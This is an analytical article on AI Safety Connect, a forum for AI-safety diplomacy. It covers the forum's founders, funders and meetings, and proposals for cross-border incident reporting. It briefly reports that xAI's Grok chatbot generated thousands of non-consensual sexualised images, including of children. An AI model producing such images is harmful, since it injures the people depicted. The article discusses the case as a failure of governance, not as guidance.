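AI Safety Connect (AISC) holds invitation-only meetings about the risks of advanced AI. It schedules them around events that already bring ministers and company executives to one city, mainly the UN General Assembly and the series of international AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023.

Hodes and Miailhe launched AI Safety Connect in Paris in early 2025, according to the press release in Electronics Media's *AI Safety Connect advances the discussion around AI risks* (2025). Hodes founded it in 2024 according to the website Populer, but that is a weak source because it also puts the Paris summit a year too early. Preparations probably began in 2024, since Hodes's team was already working that autumn on the safety database it brought to Paris.

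There is no public account of how the two men divide the work. Miailhe usually hosts, and he gave the closing speech in New York and opened the main event in New Delhi. Hodes appears more often in press statements and articles. Miailhe also runs PRISM Eval, a Paris start-up that tests AI models, so he has a commercial interest in the kind of evaluation that AISC's meetings promote.

AI Safety Connect (AISC) named four supporters of its New Delhi events but gave no amounts: the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian philanthropy; Sympatico Ventures, an investment firm; the Future of Life Institute; and AISTOF, a fund for AI safety projects. Minderoo's founder, Andrew Forrest, also gave an opening address, Eileen Donahoe of Sympatico moderated the ministerial panel, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, spoke at two of the three events. AISC calls itself a "neutral convening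 space". It may well be neutral between countries, but some of its money comes from the Future of Life Institute, which has a firm position in the debate that AISC hosts. The institute wants a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe and strong public support for it.

Diplomats call talks between governments Track 1 and talks among private experts Track 2. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), about a long-running US-China dialogue of the second kind, credits Track 2 talks with exploring problems before governments have fully developed their positions. AISC uses Track 1.5, which falls between the two and usually doesn't commit governments to anything. Officials at AISC mostly appear on panels, and some of the more technical discussion happens in closed workshops. Miailhe told the New Delhi audience that safety discussions need a faster pace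 than the summits provide, so AISC aims to hold a large meeting every six months (transcript in Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*, 2026).

### From Paris to New Delhi

| Date | Meeting | Attendance | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 February 2025 | Paris, around the AI Action Summit | About 200 | Estimate from AISC's later total |
| 25 September 2025 | New York, UN General Assembly | About 100 | Forecast in the press release |
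| 13 October 2025 | New York, workshop for frontier labs | At most 10 | Limit in the invitation |
| 18 February 2026 | New Delhi, main event | About 250 | News agency report |
| 19 February 2026 | New Delhi, industry session | Unknown | None |
| 20 February 2026 | New Delhi, ministerial panel | 128 | Event page |

Nearly all of these numbers come from AISC. AI Safety Connect's *AI Safety Frontier Lab Coordination Workshop* (2025) gives a combined total of more than 300 participants for Paris and the UN, which leaves about 200 for Paris if the New York forecast was right. The 250 for New Delhi comes from Lokmat Times' *AI Safety Connect convenes 250 global leaders in New Delhi* (2026), an unedited agency report. AISC had used the same number in its invitation, so it may be the expected attendance rather than a count.

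The Paris meeting is the least documented of the large ones, and its only known result is the launch of Hodes's database. According to Communications of the ACM, its speakers came from universities, nonprofits and technology companies, and governments joined at the second meeting, in New York. AISC's diplomacy, in the usual sense, therefore seems to have started there.

The UN missions of Singapore, Canada and Brazil co-hosted that second meeting with the UN Development Programme. Finland's foreign minister, Elina Valtonen, and Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, spoke. Perhaps more important for AISC's purpose, the panels included people from Microsoft and the Frontier Model Forum (the large American AI companies' safety association) as well as a vice-president of the Chinese cloud company UCloud and a vice dean from Tsinghua University in Beijing. Few public events on AI safety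 have that mix. Another 187 people went to a closing reception at the Yale Club, according to AI Safety Connect's *UNGA AI Week Closing Reception* (2025). That is nearly twice as many as AISC expected at the meeting.

AISC also used the New York meeting to promote the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign for an international agreement on what AI systems must never do and what people must never use them for. More than 200 prominent people had signed it. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and another co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argued at the meeting that scientists should share what they know and politicians should then agree on the limits. He compared the task to the diplomacy that prevented the worst outcomes of nuclear technology.

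The October workshop continued the same campaign on a much smaller scale. AISC and the French safety centre CeSIA invited safety researchers from frontier labs and independent organisations to a two-hour session. Participants spoke for themselves, not their employers, under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The plan was to spend half an hour on what stops labs from coordinating, then 45 minutes on how to define a red line precisely enough to check whether a company has crossed it. AISC called the workshop a pilot for a series of international workshops in 2026. It is not known which labs sent people or what the participants concluded.

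The New Delhi meeting was the most ambitious. The main event had nine panel sessions, workshops and demonstrations of safety tools. AISC hosted it with the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, a scientific society that the computer scientist Stuart Russell directs. The Dutch prime minister, Dick Schoof, spoke, and staff from Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Amazon Web Services sat on panels. At a side session with 95 attendees, the computing society ACM launched a guide for governments on whether to buy or build a language model, according to AI Safety Connect (2026). The next day's industry session covered safety practices in the private sector. AI Safety Connect's *Shared Responsibility* announced it as a joint event with the consultancy DGA Group. Miailhe said AISC would soon publish the results of its closed talks with senior industry figures, but it is unclear whether it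 did.

The ministerial panel on 20 February took place inside the official summit, in a 200-seat hall, according to AI Safety Connect's *International AI Safety Coordination*. It was the most specific discussion. Mathias Cormann, the OECD's secretary-general, named shared incident reporting as the most urgent piece of safety infrastructure. He said 25 organisations had already reported how they manage AI risks under a G7 code of conduct, and the next step was to share information about failures and near misses. In time this could become an international incident response centre, where companies could report in good faith without legal or commercial penalties. Gobind Singh Deo, Malaysia's digital minister, was more interested in enforcement, since standards remain "strong on paper" if no agency can apply them. Tallinn wanted the labs to slow down. He also said private investors had lost their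 influence over the leading AI companies, which is awkward for AISC because it wants to bring investors into the conversation.

These meetings show that Hodes and Miailhe can attract ministers, leading scientists and large companies. It is much harder to find a decision that any of them changed as a result. Teo told the panel that Singapore would update its list of research priorities for AI safety. GovInsider's *Sustained efforts needed to build global trust in an AI-driven era* (2026) reported that over 100 contributors from 13 countries met in Singapore that May and produced a new version. But Singapore organised the work, and Teo was announcing a plan that already existed. The red lines campaign aimed for an agreement between governments in 2026, according to AI Safety Connect's announcement of a New Delhi workshop (2026). In September of that year, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic,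 was still proposing a narrow agreement against using AI to develop biological weapons.

Miailhe ended the New Delhi panel by saying that he hoped to hold a fourth edition at the UN General Assembly in September 2026. There is no known report that it took place. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) describes a high-level Security Council meeting in New York on 23 September at which Amodei, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Sam Altman spoke, but it does not mention AISC.

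### Why a diplomatic problem?

Hodes said before the first UN meeting that AI safety is "no longer a technical issue" but "a diplomatic one", and that it needs the kind of cooperation that governs nuclear security or climate change. On this view, no single company or country can contain the risks. A lab that spends longer on testing may lose ground to one that doesn't, and a government that restrains its own companies may only help another country's. Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had both called for a slowdown at Davos, but Tallinn said in New Delhi a month later that he thought neither could slow down alone.

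Hodes's line goes too far as a description of the whole problem. At the meeting it advertised, Bengio said that researchers "don't know how to design AI that won't harm people". An agreement to build only safe systems would achieve little until somebody can tell which systems are safe. In New Delhi, Russell described the problem better, as both a technical challenge of building safe systems and a governance challenge of making sure that nobody builds unsafe ones. Hodes's own database of technical safety measures suggests that he would agree.

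Hodes also complains about the summits. He said in New Delhi that the word "safety" "keeps missing from the title", and he feared it was missing from the agenda too. He is right about the titles. Britain hosted an AI Safety Summit in 2023, France an AI Action Summit in 2025 and India an AI Impact Summit in 2026. The international network of national AI safety institutes has also dropped the word from its name. Teo calls it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in *Closing remarks by Minister Josephine Teo*. Siddiqui likewise says in Fudan University's *Interview with Saad Siddiqui* (2026) that international attention has moved from safety to action and impact. The evidence on the agenda is more mixed, because India's summit did include AISC's ministerial panel.

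### What the Grok case was meant to prove

The most detailed proposals connected with Hodes are in Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* (2026). He probably co-wrote it, since the site's contributor page, *Cyrus Hodes*, lists an article by him under the same image caption, and the text uses "we". The article appeared after the New Delhi summit ended on 20 February, but its exact date is uncertain.

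In December 2025 users found that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, would "undress" people in photographs they uploaded. It produced thousands of sexualised images an hour without the consent of the people in them, some of whom were children. Malaysia and Indonesia banned Grok. The British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation, French authorities raided the Paris offices of Musk's social network X, and California's attorney general ordered xAI to stop. The company then blocked such images only in places where they were illegal. The article describes this as an easy case, because child sexual abuse material is not protected speech anywhere, and attributes the poor result to missing channels between governments rather than a lack of political will.

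It proposes two remedies. One is a rapid response network of the AI safety institutes in Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, India and Canada, with China included. Members would be bound to exchange data within 24 to 48 hours whenever an AI harm crossed a border. The other is a set of incident notification agreements between major economies, modeled on nuclear hotlines. When one country's regulator identified a serious harm, the others would be legally required to respond with whatever domestic powers they have, or at least to meet a minimum that every signatory could manage.

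If this had existed in December 2025, Ofcom might have alerted the British institute as soon as it saw the images. Within two days, the other institutes would have received details such as which requests got past Grok's safeguards and how many images were circulating. The notification agreements would then have required India, Canada, the EU and the United States to act under their own laws. xAI would have faced demands from all of its large markets at once, which would have made a fix in only a few countries look much less attractive.

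That would be an improvement, but Grok is an odd example to base it on. The images were public, and the article says that major jurisdictions responded within days, so sharing data faster would have changed little. The network would be more useful for a failure that outsiders cannot see, such as a lab discovering that its model helps people design dangerous pathogens. The duty to respond matters more in the Grok case, but it is the vaguest part of the plan, since the article never says what the minimum response would be. Malaysia and Indonesia, which acted most forcefully, are not listed as network members.

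The institutes may also be too weak for the job. In Technology and Security's *Velocity Shock*, a June 2026 podcast, Miailhe called them underfunded and short of scientific capacity, and said they should not necessarily be regulators. An institute that cannot make a company hand over data would have little to send its partners within 48 hours.

The timetable is another weak point. Altman had told the summit that the world urgently needs something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for AI. The article supports this as a distant goal but says that the IAEA took a decade to ratify, whereas notification agreements could start within months. In fact, the agency opened in July 1957, less than four years after the United States proposed it in December 1953. There is a precedent for a fast notification agreement. After the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986, states adopted a convention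 on reporting nuclear accidents in September, and it took effect in October. But that convention was a treaty, states signed it only because of a disaster, and the IAEA already existed to run it.

Incident reporting has gained support since the article appeared. At the Security Council meeting in September 2026, Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them. Altman asked for fast reporting and secure channels between governments and technical experts. Hodes made the case early but was not the first, since Cormann described the OECD's work on a common reporting framework at AISC's panel. None of these speakers is known to have taken the idea from the article.

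### Washington, the middle powers and the talk shop

The plan needs the United States, home to xAI and most other frontier labs. In the same week as AISC's first UN meeting, Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, told the UN that "we totally reject all efforts by international bodies" to assert centralised control over AI. He wanted governance to respect nations' independence and sovereignty.

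Hodes's proposals partly avoid this objection. A hotline between two governments is not a central authority, and each country would respond under its own laws. The US government has also become more interested in incidents. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that its new AI task force had told an official, Emil Michael, to set up reporting mechanisms. But an American reporting system falls far short of a legal duty to act on a complaint from Paris or Beijing. China's membership makes this harder still, because a network that includes both powers would have to withstand US pressure on countries to choose between them. According to Caixin Global's *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI* (2026), Washington has reportedly warned signatories of its AI Opportunity Statement that they cannot also join the AI organisation that China launched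 with 29 countries in July 2026.

AISC has responded to American reluctance by courting the middle powers, countries with large economies or useful technology but no frontier labs comparable to those in the United States and China. Schoof told the New Delhi meeting that together they "form the majority" and are not powerless. Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, argues that these countries lack leverage over AI development. Teo conceded part of this at an AISC event, saying that the technology Singapore relies on comes from elsewhere and that small states don't always get to set the rules.

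The Grok case suggests that both sides are partly right. Countries without a frontier lab made xAI change its product inside their borders, but they had no visible leverage over how it trained the model or what it offered elsewhere. To get further they would have to act together, but they also compete with each other. Miailhe said in the podcast that when a government sets conditions for a new data centre, the company may reply that it will build in Thailand or Malaysia instead. The middle powers have more leverage over the supply of chips and chipmaking machines, in which South Korea and the Netherlands are strong. Using it to slow AI development would cost their own companies a great deal, and neither government has offered to do so. Leicht's argument therefore holds for the risk that worries AISC's founders most, loss of control over systems still inside the labs.

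The article also answers the complaint that such forums only talk. It accepts that dialogue alone does not solve problems, but argues that without trusted channels between governments, industry and civil society, harms will continue with no effective way to respond together. As evidence that cooperation works, it cites the safety commitments that the White House coordinated among AI companies in 2023 and the Frontier Model Forum that followed. These examples only weakly support the case for such forums. The White House had power over the companies that a conference organiser lacks, the commitments were voluntary, and xAI, as the article notes, had not signed them.

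A better defence of AISC comes from Chatham House, the London policy institute, which considers proactive cooperation on AI unlikely. It thinks a lasting system may emerge only from a crisis, once doing nothing is clearly worse than coordinating. If that is right, it would help if officials in different capitals already knew each other and had a draft agreement ready. Miailhe gave much the same reason in 2025, when he said he wanted the world to be prepared to respond together once AI reaches dangerous thresholds. This defence is hard to test before a crisis, and it would justify almost any number of meetings. It is more convincing when the meetings produce something officials could use, and so far AISC has published little of that kind from its closed sessions. In July, Hodes (2026) raised the same doubt about the summits in *Who Governs AI When the World Is Divided*, asking whether they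 are building anything durable or whether geopolitical rivalry is "quietly hollowing it out".
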